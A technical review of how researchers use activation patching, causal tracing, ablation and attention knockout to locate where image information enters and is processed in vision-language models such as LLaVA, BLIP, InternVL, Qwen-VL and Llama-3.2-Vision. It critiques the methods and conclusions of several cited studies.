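| Semantic image pair | The question and the other labels | Which sites carry the labelled difference, along with any difference in background? |
| Local edit | The question and most of the pixels | Which sites carry this attribute, object or relation? |
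| Mirror flip | The question and the objects shown | Which sites carry the difference between left and right? |

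## Patching the vision encoder and the connector

In LLaVA-1.5, the language backbone gets all its information about the image from the connector's 576 output vectors. Replacing all of them with those saved from another photograph therefore has the same effect as swapping the photographs, and so does replacing every vector at one layer of the vision encoder. The restoration score must be 1 in both cases, as it must when every vector at one layer of the backbone is replaced.

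To locate information, the researcher has to replace only some of the tokens, one attention head's output, or one direction in the vectors (a weighted combination of their entries). The effect of such a patch depends on the connector.

### How the connector changes what a patch means

LLaVA's MLP connector processes each encoder vector separately, so visual token 200 depends only on encoder vector 200. Restoring that vector just before the connector therefore has the same effect as restoring the visual token just after it. Each token also corresponds to the same image position as its encoder vector, so patching the tokens over the cow is roughly equivalent to patching the representation of the cow, although attention inside the encoder has already spread some information about the cow to other positions.

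InternVL3.5 keeps the grid but makes it coarser by merging each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. It also processes a large image twice, once as a small version of the whole picture and once as a set of high-resolution tiles, so the same object appears in two groups of tokens. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced an object's tokens with an average visual vector and asked InternVL3.5-8B for the object's bounding box. Accuracy fell by 36.4 percentage points when they replaced only the tokens from the small version, by 9.7 points when they replaced only those from the tiles, and by 61.4 points when they replaced both. A researcher who patches only one group therefore leaves the model with the object's tokens in the other.

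BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, uses a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from the whole image through cross-attention, and the backbone receives only the 32 outputs. Query 7 may draw mostly on the cow in one photograph and on the grass in another. Restoring its output restores whatever it gathered, so a heatmap of the queries doesn't show which parts of the picture matter. To restore a region, the researcher has to patch the encoder's vectors before the Q-Former, which can change all 32 outputs at once.

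Image features enter Qwen3-VL's backbone at several layers. Its DeepStack design takes features from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of the vision encoder and adds them in the first three layers of the backbone, in addition to the usual visual tokens. Replacing only those visual tokens leaves the added features unchanged. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* when they exchanged information about objects' positions between two images. Patching the connector's output changed the answer in Qwen2-VL-7B but had no effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the answer changed only when they patched the backbone from layer 1 onward. A researcher who didn't know about DeepStack could easily conclude from the failed connector patch that the encoder contributes nothing.

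Corruption raises the same difficulty. Liu, Zhong and colleagues built a separate patching interface for each model family, but they describe Qwen3-VL as only joining visual tokens to the text. They add noise at the first layer, so clean image information can enter after that layer unless the noise also covers the DeepStack features. Accuracy still fell to chance, so any clean features that entered weren't enough to answer the questions.

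### Where written text in an image becomes usable

DeepStack might also change how deep in the backbone the model does its work. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tested this for reading signs, labels and screens. They took photographs from a dataset called EgoTextVQA and made a second version of each with the text painted over. For 315 images, they computed the difference between the two versions' states at each backbone layer $l$:

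$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{original}} - h_l^{\text{inpainted}}$$

Principal component analysis then gave them the directions $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ along which these differences vary most. On new images with the text intact, they deleted the first $N$ directions from the state of every token:

$$h_l' = h_l - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_l \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

If the model then reads text less accurately, its reading depended on those directions at that layer. The intervention removes information from the backbone instead of restoring it, so it tests whether that information is necessary but can't identify which tokens carried the text.

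The first direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation at layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the largest drop in reading accuracy for four of their five models on three datasets, with the layer where it occurred and that layer's relative depth. The directions always came from EgoTextVQA.

| Model | Image features enter | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | at several layers | 69.6 points, layer 18 (50%) | 30.8 points, layer 30 (83%) | 22.0 points, layer 4 (11%) |
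| Qwen3-VL-2B | at several layers | 62.4 points, layer 26 (93%) | 20.0 points, layer 26 (93%) | 72.0 points, layer 26 (93%) |
| Phi-4 | once | 44.3 points, layer 8 (25%) | 4.0 points, layer 1 (3%) | 18.0 points, layer 10 (31%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | once | 75.3 points, layer 2 (6%) | 69.0 points, layer 2 (6%) | 29.0 points, layer 17 (49%) |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that models with a single entry point process text early, at 6 to 25% of their depth, and DeepStack models process it around the middle because their first layers are still receiving visual features. Qwen3-VL-8B fits this account, since it is most sensitive at layer 17 of 36. But the 2B model's sensitivity peaks near the last layers on every dataset, and the peaks of Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5 shift a lot when the images change.

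The early peak in InternVL3.5 is also doubtful because deleting one direction at layer 2 damaged the model's vision generally, lowering its accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 69.2% to 25.0%. Deleting five directions at layers 19 to 22 cut reading accuracy by 73.2 points but left spatial accuracy at 65.5%. The most selective effect on reading was therefore in the middle of the network, much as in Qwen3-VL-4B.

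The directions seem to concern text. When Steinberg and Gal derived directions from images in which they had painted over random boxes without text, deleting those directions changed reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. The evidence for a link to connector design is weaker, because all the DeepStack models come from one family and also differ from the others in their encoders and training. Training two models that differ only in whether they use DeepStack would be a much better test.

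### Single tokens inside the encoder

Researchers have done far less patching in the encoder than in the backbone. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports backbone patches for 900 samples across nine models, whereas the main token-by-token trace of CLIP covers 100 samples.

One difficulty is that, across the encoder's layers, a vector's content gradually stops matching its position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in a vision transformer trained to count objects, with no language model attached. Copying the vector of an additional object into the run on a one-object image raised the count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying an object's vector from the one-object image onto an object in the two-object image lowered the count from 2 to 1, even though this only replaced one object with another. By that stage, the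 vector evidently also contained information about the rest of the scene.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced CLIP itself, one token and one encoder layer at a time. They corrupted the image with noise and used its similarity to a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" as the output. The correlation between a token's restoration score and its overlap with the box around the described object was 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-2, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 under two kinds of corruption. They conclude that the tokens with the most causal influence often lie outside the object.

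Their measure of overlap makes this conclusion less certain. They divided the area shared by patch and box by the total area the two cover, so a patch completely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. One token they cite, with a restoration score of 0.718 and an overlap of "only" 0.049, could well be in the middle of the object. The measure also gives higher values to patches inside small boxes than to patches inside large ones, which adds noise to the correlation when many images are pooled. Several other tokens with high restoration scores had no overlap, so some of the effect is probably real, but comparing patches inside the box with patches outside it would be more informative.

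Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, patched LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP to study why models agree with plainly false statements about images, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear." LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of such statements. Thube copied states from runs in which a model rejected a false statement into runs in which it accepted one. Over 420 trials, about 23% of the patches corrected LLaVA's answer. In CLIP, patches to the pooled vector (which summarises the whole image) and to the projection that follows it raised the image's cosine similarity to the correct text by an average of 0.05 to 0.07.

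These numbers are hard to use. CLIP's projection maps images into the space they share with captions, while LLaVA's connector takes the patch vectors, so the CLIP result doesn't apply to anything LLaVA receives. Thube doesn't report the gap between the unpatched runs, which is needed to convert 0.06 into a restoration score. The two runs are also supposed to differ only in the statement. If so, the states of CLIP's image encoder would be identical in both, and patching them could change nothing. For LLaVA-1.5, Thube credits the repairs mainly to cross-attention layers, which that model does not have.

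### Left and right

Cui and colleagues give the most careful evidence of what the encoder contributes. They used images of three items in a row or column, such as a red, a green and a blue square, and asked for the color of the square to the left of the green one. They tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, generally with 100 pairs of images per setting, all of which the models answered correctly before patching.

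The red square is on the left and the blue square on the right in the first image of a pair, and they trade places in the second. Cui and colleagues replaced the red square's vectors in the first image with the red square's vectors from the second, and did the same for blue. Each color therefore stayed in the same place in the token sequence, but its vectors now came from a square on the opposite side. The backbone would still answer "red" if it relied only on token order, but "blue" if it relied on position information from the encoder.

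Patching only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but patching the vertical strips around them did, both at the connector's output and in the backbone up to layer 24 of Qwen2-VL-7B. Cui and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the objects' tokens to predict each object's position (left, middle or right), and it predicted the same position from background tokens above and below the object. They conclude that the encoder spreads position information over the background.

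The strips are large, though. Qwen2-VL-7B had a 12 by 12 grid of visual tokens, with squares of 2 by 2 tokens and strips 4 tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the grid, two of them contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain 8. In Gemma-3-4B, the strips were 3 tokens wide on a 16 by 16 grid, and patching them still worked for rows but failed for columns.

To find out what the backbone can do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information. They replaced each square's vectors with those from an image containing only a square of the same color, placed in the middle, and the background vectors with those from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. With the position information removed, patching only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The backbone can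 apparently work out the order itself, but this matters much less when the encoder has already supplied the order. Pixtral-12B is an exception, because patching its strips had an effect only in backbone layers 8 to 17, but it answered just 55% of the questions about squares correctly even without patching.

The position information also affects answers about natural photographs. Cui and colleagues added their classifier's position directions to all visual tokens for questions about COCO photographs. At one fixed strength, this corrected 26.8% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 42.6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 7.7% and 13.1%. Choosing the best strength for each question raised the corrected shares to 40.2% and 54.5%, but this requires knowing the answer.

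*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reaches a similar conclusion by mirroring position codes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, mirroring the encoder's horizontal codes gave the same answer as flipping the image on 84.3 to 93.2% of left-right questions. Mirroring the backbone's codes changed the answer on at most 2.8% of the questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. Some of the encoder effect is disruption, which can produce the flipped answer because there are only two options, and shifting the encoder's codes by half the grid also changed most answers. But random rearrangements of the codes changed answers more often, by 19 to 31 percentage points, when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it.

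This study also found that, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect came from the four encoder blocks in which patches attend to the whole image, and mostly from the last of them. The other blocks restrict attention to small windows. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) gives some indirect support for the encoder's importance. It compared LLaVA variants trained with different image encoders and found that the choice of encoder strongly affected spatial performance.

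### Drawing a box around an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where position information comes from. They studied LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InternVL3.5-8B on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images, asking each model to name the objects and to give a target object's bounding box. To exclude objects that the models could guess from the background, they kept only those that the models stopped reporting after an editing tool removed them from the image.

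Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens, about 8% of the total, at the connector's output. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for boxes from 35.3% to 5.9% and its score for naming from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left the scores at 35.1% and 56.6%. The object's tokens clearly matter here, whereas Kumar S and colleagues found a weak correlation. The results may differ partly because Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced all of an object's tokens together, while restoring a single token inside CLIP leaves the rest of the object corrupted.

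The arrangement of tokens within the object mattered less. Shuffling them left LLaVA-1.5-7B's box score unchanged, and copying object tokens into the surrounding area enlarged the predicted boxes to match. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model groups similar tokens into a container and outputs its edges. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, shuffling within the object nearly halved the box score, from 72.6% to 37.7%, so this explanation fits LLaVA much better.

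They also trained classifiers to recover each token's row and column at every layer, using 50,000 ImageNet images. Position was easy to recover early in the vision encoder but had mostly disappeared by its end, except at the four corners of the image. It became recoverable again in the backbone, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. They conclude that the backbone reconstructs the layout from the order of the tokens.

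The two accounts may be compatible, because they concern different levels of precision. To answer "left" or "right", a model needs only a rough position, which can remain in the encoder's output even when a classifier can't identify the exact column. A bounding box requires coordinates, and the order of the tokens gives position on a much finer scale. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's box score fell to 1.9%, while naming improved slightly. The two accounts also rely on different models, and nobody has yet run both tasks and both kinds of intervention on the same model.

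Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched the heads inside the backbone on 50 images, copying each head's activations from the run on the original photograph into the run with the object removed. The heads that helped most were in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. Only two of the ten strongest heads for boxes in LLaVA, and one in InternVL3.5, were also among the ten strongest for recognising the object. Disabling the recognition heads still made the boxes worse, which suggests that the model has to identify an object before it can outline it.

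### Patching between words and image regions

All these patches move visual vectors into visual positions. Copying the state of the word "brown" onto the white cow's tokens would instead move a text vector into visual positions. Such a patch assumes that a layer handles both kinds of vector in the same way, and early layers may not.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a CLIP encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2b-it with a linear connector. They trained only the connector, so the language model kept the features it had learned from text. They then applied sparse autoencoders trained on the text-only model's states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a layer's states from a small number of features with describable meanings. If it can rebuild a visual token accurately from a few features,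 the token resembles the text states of that layer.

They could not in the early layers. Across 5,000 examples, the error and the number of active features settled only around layer 18 of 26. On another 1,000, GPT-4o judged whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture, and the match rate also levelled off around layer 18. So the visual tokens leave the connector with the right dimensions for the backbone, but they do not yet resemble its representations of words.

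If copying "brown" onto the cow's positions at layer 5 changes nothing, the model may not use color from those positions, or the copied vector may be in the wrong form. From around layer 18 in this model, a wrong form becomes a less likely explanation. LLaVA could differ because its training also adjusts the backbone. Venhoff and colleagues did no patching themselves.

Replacing visual vectors with words can also change how strongly the model attends to their positions. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced selected visual vectors in PaliGemma-3B with the most similar words from the image's caption, and attention to those positions rose throughout the network. A stronger effect on the answer could therefore come from the extra attention as much as from the word's meaning.

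Shanbhag and colleagues also copied states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Doing this for visual tokens hardly changed the output. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.20, compared with 34.23 for text tokens. They take this as proof that visual states change little or not at all across the layers. But the text patch overwrote the last token and with it the prediction, while visual tokens in the final layers have little opportunity left to affect the answer. Copying the same visual states into the middle layers produced a divergence of 0.89.

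A researcher who wants to patch a word's vector into an image region should therefore first copy in a visual vector from an image of a brown cow, at the same layer and position. If the visual vector changes the answer but the word's vector does not, the region matters and the word's vector is probably in the wrong form.

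## BLIP: tracing an image that enters through cross-attention

BLIP's question encoder attends to the image in every layer, so information from the corrupted image keeps entering the encoder after a researcher has restored a question token. This makes traces of BLIP harder to interpret than traces of LLaVA.

### The late layers stand out

In the first causal tracing study of a vision-language model, Palit and colleagues used the color questions from COCO-QA, a dataset of one-word-answer questions about photographs. BLIP answered most of the color questions correctly. It answered only 26.30% of the location questions correctly, partly because it worded its answers differently from the dataset.

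They restored one question token at one layer at a time to make a heatmap of the question encoder, and did the same for the answer decoder. On average over 200 questions, only layer 11 of the encoder (the last layer, counting from 0) had a large effect. In the decoder, layers 9 to 11 stood out.

Layer 11 of BLIP's encoder mattered at every question token, whereas in GPT-2 XL the decisive middle-layer state was at the last token of the subject. No single word seems to have this role by the end of BLIP's encoder, where restoring "color" helps as much as restoring "animal".

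Palit and colleagues offered two explanations. BLIP may process image and text independently through the middle layers and combine them only in the last one. Alternatively, the final layers may override the earlier ones, which could still weakly influence the answer. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### How the corrupted image returns

BLIP's design suggests another explanation, which is an inference from the architecture and not a finding of the study. The later layers may undo an early restoration by mixing the corrupted image back in. If a researcher restores token $i$ after layer $l$, its state at the end of the encoder is, leaving out normalisation,

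$$h_i^{(11)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{11} \left( a_i^{(k)} + c_i^{*(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

where $c^*$ is what cross-attention brings in from the corrupted patches. After a restoration at layer 3, the sum contains eight of these corrupted terms. After one at layer 10 it contains a single term, and after one at layer 11 it contains none. Self-attention adds to the damage, because the other question tokens are still corrupted.

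This would favor the last layer even if all twelve layers contributed equally in normal use. If each later layer destroyed 60% of the patch's remaining effect, a patch at layer 11 would keep its full effect, one at layer 10 would keep 40%, one at layer 9 would keep 16%, and one at layer 5 would keep less than 1%. The heatmap would show a dark column at the last layer and almost nothing before it, much like the one for BLIP.

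The same problem affects the decoder, because all its layers read the question vectors, which stay corrupted while the researcher patches the decoder. Part of the decoder's result is also fixed in advance, since restoring the final state at the position that predicts the answer must give a score of 1. The model computes the answer's probability directly from that state. The decoder's effects may extend over three layers instead of one because its input is less extreme. Normalisation keeps the question vectors at an ordinary size, while the encoder reads patch vectors that noise can make several times too large.

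In this account, the late layers override the early ones only because the experiment feeds them a corrupted image. In an ordinary run, layers 4 to 11 receive the same image of a brown cow as layer 3 and can add to the evidence for "brown". If this is right, the heatmap shows how well a restored state survives the corrupted image, and little about where BLIP first combines image and text.

Replacing the noise with an ordinary photograph helps to separate these explanations. If BLIP didn't use the image before layer 11, restoring earlier layers should have no effect, whichever image the corrupted run contains. But the semantic pairs described earlier revealed effects in MLPs in the middle of the encoder that didn't show up with noise, which is evidence against this explanation.

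Palit and colleagues suggested that future work restore several sites at once. A more direct test would be to give BLIP the intact photograph and switch off cross-attention after a chosen layer. If BLIP still answered "brown", information about the color must have reached the question's tokens by that layer.

### Three cross-attention heads

Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP's cross-attention heads one at a time to look for the ones that bring in the image. They restored each head's output at the token of the correct option, such as "puppy", and measured the change in the logit difference. They did this with both image pairs and replaced answer options.

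They justified the study partly by writing that Palit and colleagues had focused on MLPs in BLIP's decoder and therefore couldn't show how the model combines image and text. This is a mistake, even though Vedant Palit is an author of both papers. The earlier study restored whole states in both the question encoder and the decoder.

Golovanevsky and colleagues called a head "universal" if its effect was consistently more than two standard deviations above the average across the datasets. BLIP's question encoder has 144 cross-attention heads, so about three would pass this threshold on a single dataset if the effects were normally distributed. The same heads passed it repeatedly, which is stronger evidence than passing once. The table lists these heads by layer and head number.

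| Head | Corruption that reveals it | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| L0.H11 | Text | Away from outlier patches and evenly over the rest |
| L3.H0 | Image and text | To the region that matches the word |
| L5.H3 | Image | Away from the object and toward outlier patches |

L3.H0 links nouns to the matching objects, and in photographs of faces it links emotions such as anger to the area around the mouth. L5.H3 avoids an object in other images, but on faces it reduces attention to outlier patches, which attract extremely high attention despite containing little useful information about the object.

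With a pair of photographs, the question is the same in both runs, so any difference in a head's output comes from the image. L3.H0 and L5.H3 therefore show that image information reaches the option's token by layers 3 and 5. This information also affects the answer, even though at least six later layers attend to the wrong photograph. Other important cross-attention heads are spread over layers 0 to 9. These results are strong evidence against the idea that BLIP keeps image and text apart until layer 11.

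However, this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which include the possible answers. When a question contains "puppy", BLIP can link the word to a region of the image straight away. "What is the color of the animal?" does not contain the answer, "brown", so BLIP may combine image and text later for such questions. Patching the same heads on COCO-QA's color questions, with recolored photographs for the corrupted runs, would show whether it does.

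Because BLIP attends to the image repeatedly, it is also harder to sort heads by modality. L0.H11 had a clear effect only when the text changed, and Golovanevsky and colleagues classify it as a text head. But after an image swap, eleven later layers attend to the wrong photograph, whereas after a change to the question they all attend to the right one. This alone could make an early head look like a text head. The three heads fit this explanation, with the text head in layer 0, the shared head in layer 3 and the image head in layer 5, but three are too few to tell whether a head's layer affects how it is classified.

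Golovanevsky and colleagues also report that image corruption moved the logit difference by up to 20% on SVO-Probes and MIT-States, compared with 6% for text corruption. They conclude that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text. Their choice of cross-attention heads favors this result, because BLIP takes in the image through cross-attention, while much of the text's influence passes through self-attention and MLPs. They don't divide the effects by the gap between the unpatched runs, so the result may reflect that swapping a photograph changes BLIP's answer more than swapping the options does.

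### What the attention maps can't show

The functions in the table come from attention maps, while the importance of the heads comes from patching. Patching shows that L3.H0's output helps BLIP choose "puppy", and the map shows that the head attends to the puppy. Neither result shows that the head helps because it attends there. Its output also depends on what it copies from each patch, and the vision encoder has already spread information about the puppy to other patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues note that attention gives a plausible but not necessarily faithful explanation of a prediction. To test the link, a researcher could block L3.H0's attention to only the puppy's patches and check whether restoring the head still helps.

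Their name for what L5.H3 does, "object suppression", is even less supported by the evidence. Outlier patches may carry information about the image as a whole, so a head that attends to them could be collecting that information rather than suppressing anything.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a misleading map of this kind, from a model that assesses pain in sheep from their faces and uses cross-attention to clinical terms. The attention looked well organised by facial region, but a fixed mask had produced almost all the visible structure in the map. The learned gate that controls cross-attention stayed open, with an average value of 0.411, yet removing cross-attention lowered the model's kappa, a measure of agreement, by only 0.010, well within the variation between test runs.

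Gate values alone are also weak evidence of how much each layer uses the image. DeepMind's Flamingo, an early model that added gated cross-attention to a frozen language model, learned larger gate values in the deeper layers of its 3-billion-parameter version. This could suggest that those layers use the image more, but *Flamingo* (2022) cautions that the size of the activations before the gates may also vary with depth.

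Golovanevsky and colleagues again rely on attention maps to compare BLIP with LLaVA. They patched LLaVA's self-attention heads at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt. The average logit difference there reached 0.4 for some heads, but it never exceeded 0.016 at the correct option's token. The LLaVA heads that mattered under both image and text corruption only damped outliers, and none linked a word to its image region. They conclude that cross-attention in BLIP grounds words in the image, while self-attention in LLaVA does not.

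This conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. The LLaVA maps cover the heads that mattered under both corruptions but leave out a dozen that mattered only when the image changed. Those would be the obvious place to look for grounding, and one of the three heads mapped in BLIP was of this kind. LLaVA may also locate information at other positions and then collect it at the end of the prompt. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found heads in LLaVA that help to recognise and outline objects. The list of LLaVA heads is also uncertain, because one head differs between the text and the table, and the count is seven in the text but six in the appendix.

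### Llama-3.2-Vision

BLIP is a small model from 2022, and its separate question encoder is unusual today. Llama-3.2-Vision, which Meta released in 2024, puts cross-attention inside a large language model. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.2-Vision combines features from several layers of the vision encoder and supplies them to cross-attention layers spaced evenly through the language model. The language model also produces the answer, so there is no separate decoder.

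*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) still listed cross-attention in models that generate text from images as an open research area. Liu, Zhong and colleagues have since included Llama-3.2-Vision in their patching study of object hallucination. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested which of the model's cross-attention layers matter by switching some of them off in the 90-billion-parameter version, which has 100 layers in total. The table gives the model's performance as a percentage of its normal score, with up to 5,000 questions per benchmark.

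| Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Spatial (CV-Bench) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within layers 10–65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Only those outside 10–65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Within layers 15–65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Only those outside 15–65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The range from 15 to 65 contains about half of the evenly spaced cross-attention layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference between the lower two rows. (The multiple-choice average for the last row lacks two benchmarks.) The outer layers seem to contribute very little on their own. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 63% of its score on GQA and 55% on VQAv2, the two open-ended benchmarks here. Llama's 45% with only the outer layers is lower than either. The models differ, but a score this low suggests that the outer layers do little to replace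 the missing ones and may even disrupt the answer.

This ablation is close to the cut-off test that BLIP still lacks. Removing every cross-attention layer after layer 65 of the 90B model barely affects its overall performance, so the image information it needs enters well before the end. This doesn't directly contradict BLIP's heatmap, because BLIP's twelve encoder layers are followed by twelve decoder layers, so the encoder's last layer corresponds to the middle of a single network like Llama. The methods also differ, since ablation shows which layers the model can do without, while patching shows which states carry the answer.

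Llama-3.2-Vision probably presents the same difficulty for patching as BLIP. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the attention pattern over the image stayed very similar from one cross-attention layer to the next in the 11-billion-parameter version. If these layers repeatedly attend to the same features, then after a state is restored between two of them, the next one will reintroduce the corrupted features. A researcher would need to report how many cross-attention layers follow each patch, or switch off the later ones in every run.

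### The same training with three ways to add the image

Differences between BLIP, LLaVA and Llama could come from their size or training data as much as from cross-attention. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) removed much of this uncertainty by training models that differ in how the image enters but share the same vision encoder, number of visual tokens, data and training settings. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion.

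One design follows LLaVA and places visual tokens in the input sequence. Another follows Flamingo and inserts gated cross-attention between the language model's layers. Each cross-attention step computes

$$h_l^{\text{cross}} = h_l + \tanh(\alpha_l)\,\text{CA}(h_l, \tilde Z_v^l, \tilde Z_v^l)$$

where $h_l$ contains the text states, $\tilde Z_v^l$ the image features for that layer, and $\alpha_l$ a learned gate that starts at zero. A gated feed-forward step follows. The remaining design, attention-only injection, adds no cross-attention blocks. It supplies image features as extra keys and values to the model's existing self-attention, so text tokens can attend to the image and to one another in the same step.

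The LLaVA design performed best overall. Attention-only injection came close and was occasionally better, while gated cross-attention was much worse. This order held for both language model families, all sizes and both training mixtures. The LLaVA design's lead was largest for video and for reading text in images.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute the LLaVA design's lead to its visual tokens passing through every layer, where they can attend to one another. This should help the model join a word's letters across patches or compare video frames. In the other designs, each layer receives a fresh projection of the encoder's output, and these vectors never attend to one another inside the language model. When the researchers removed text-heavy images from the training data, the LLaVA design got worse on nearly every benchmark, while the others got worse on some and improved on several.

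Attention maps would not have revealed the cause here either. The LLaVA design consistently did better than attention-only injection, although both divided their attention between image and text in nearly the same way across layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues therefore intervened on the visual states. They treated the states at each layer as a grid and used a low-pass filter to remove the finest spatial detail, filtering one quarter of the network's depth at a time. Performance fell most in the LLaVA design, especially for text and charts and when they filtered the middle layers. Attention-only injection lost far less, and gated cross-attention was almost unaffected.

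They see this as causal confirmation that fine detail in the visual states gives the LLaVA design its advantage. The experiment shows that this design depends on such detail, but the comparison between designs is less fair than it looks. In the LLaVA design, a filter in the early layers also affects the visual states in all later layers. In the others, the next layer receives a new, unfiltered projection of the image, so three quarters of the network still has the detail. Repeatedly supplying image features can hide damage here, just as it can hide the effect of a restoration in BLIP. Filtering every layer at once would make the comparison fairer.

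All designs were trained on the same data for the same number of passes, but the LLaVA design used much more computation per pass. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that the others might narrow the benchmark gap somewhat with equal computation.

*ViCA* (2026) suggests that attention between visual tokens matters less than the earlier results imply. It started from a model with visual tokens in the input sequence, removed every attention step that updates those tokens, and retrained the model without a significant loss in performance. Even without retraining, blocking these updates did less harm than preventing the text from attending to the image. This could be consistent with the earlier results if most benchmarks need little exchange between patches, and only dense text and video need a lot.

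## LLaVA-type models: the layers and tokens that carry the image to the answer

In a LLaVA-type backbone, information about the brown cow can get from the visual tokens to the last token in two ways. The last token can attend to the visual tokens directly (the direct pathway), or the question's tokens can take up the information first and pass it on (the text-mediated pathway). Most studies test which pathway a model uses by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens and measuring how much worse the model's answers get.

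This method, attention knockout, changes one term in the formula for the attention weights:

$$\text{weights} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, whose products measure how well two positions match, and $d$ is their length. The mask $M$ is normally 0 for earlier positions and $-\infty$ for later ones. To stop one token from attending to another, researchers set the mask entry for that pair to $-\infty$, which reduces that pair's attention weight to zero. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the token attends more to the other positions. A drop in performance after knockout can therefore come partly from this extra attention as well as from the missing information.

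### Visual tokens can skip the first layers

Palacios and colleagues tested how much of the backbone must process the image by letting visual tokens skip layers. They copied the tokens' states from one layer to a later one and blocked the text from attending to them in the skipped layers, while the text still went through every layer. They averaged scores over six benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, on a scale where 1 is the score of the intact model and 0 is the score of a model that never receives the image.

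LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B still scored above 0.9 when the first six layers were skipped. Scores fell to the no-image level only when the skipped layers extended about halfway through the network. When Palacios and colleagues skipped five layers at a time, the largest losses came around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. Skipping five layers at the beginning or end did no harm.

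With text-only prompts, by contrast, removing just a few early layers brought performance on language tasks close to random. According to Palacios and colleagues, this is partly because early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step that visual tokens don't need.

They also blocked attention from text to image without skipping any layers, to separate the processing of the image from the transfer of its information to the text. In OneVision, blocking attention in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers did a lot of harm. The visual tokens evidently go through useful processing there before the text tokens attend to them. In LLaVA, both interventions became harmful at about the same depth.

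Fine-tuning gave similar results. LLaVA-7B reached 98.9% of its normal overall score when Palacios and colleagues fine-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of the backbone, and 93.7% when they fine-tuned only the other layers, of which there are about twice as many. The choice of layers mattered less for OneVision-4B, which reached 100.4% with layers 8 to 25 and 98.0% with the other layers.

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, replaced activations with averages instead of skipping layers. Each backbone layer has seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. For each matrix, they averaged the outputs over 100 examples, separately for visual and text tokens. They then replaced the real outputs with these averages in the first layer, the first two layers and so on, and repeated this from the last layer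 backward. They ran these sweeps for visual tokens, text tokens and both together.

A replaced layer adds no information specific to any individual visual token. It also gives all the visual tokens the same value vector, so a question token that attends to the cow receives the same information as one that attends to the grass. Models that still perform well after the replacement therefore don't need that layer to process the image or to transfer image information to the text.

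In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, replacing visual computation in many early and late layers often had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell much more once the replacement extended into the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the most sensitive layers were about 14 to 21. Replacing the text tokens' outputs lowered accuracy at almost every layer.

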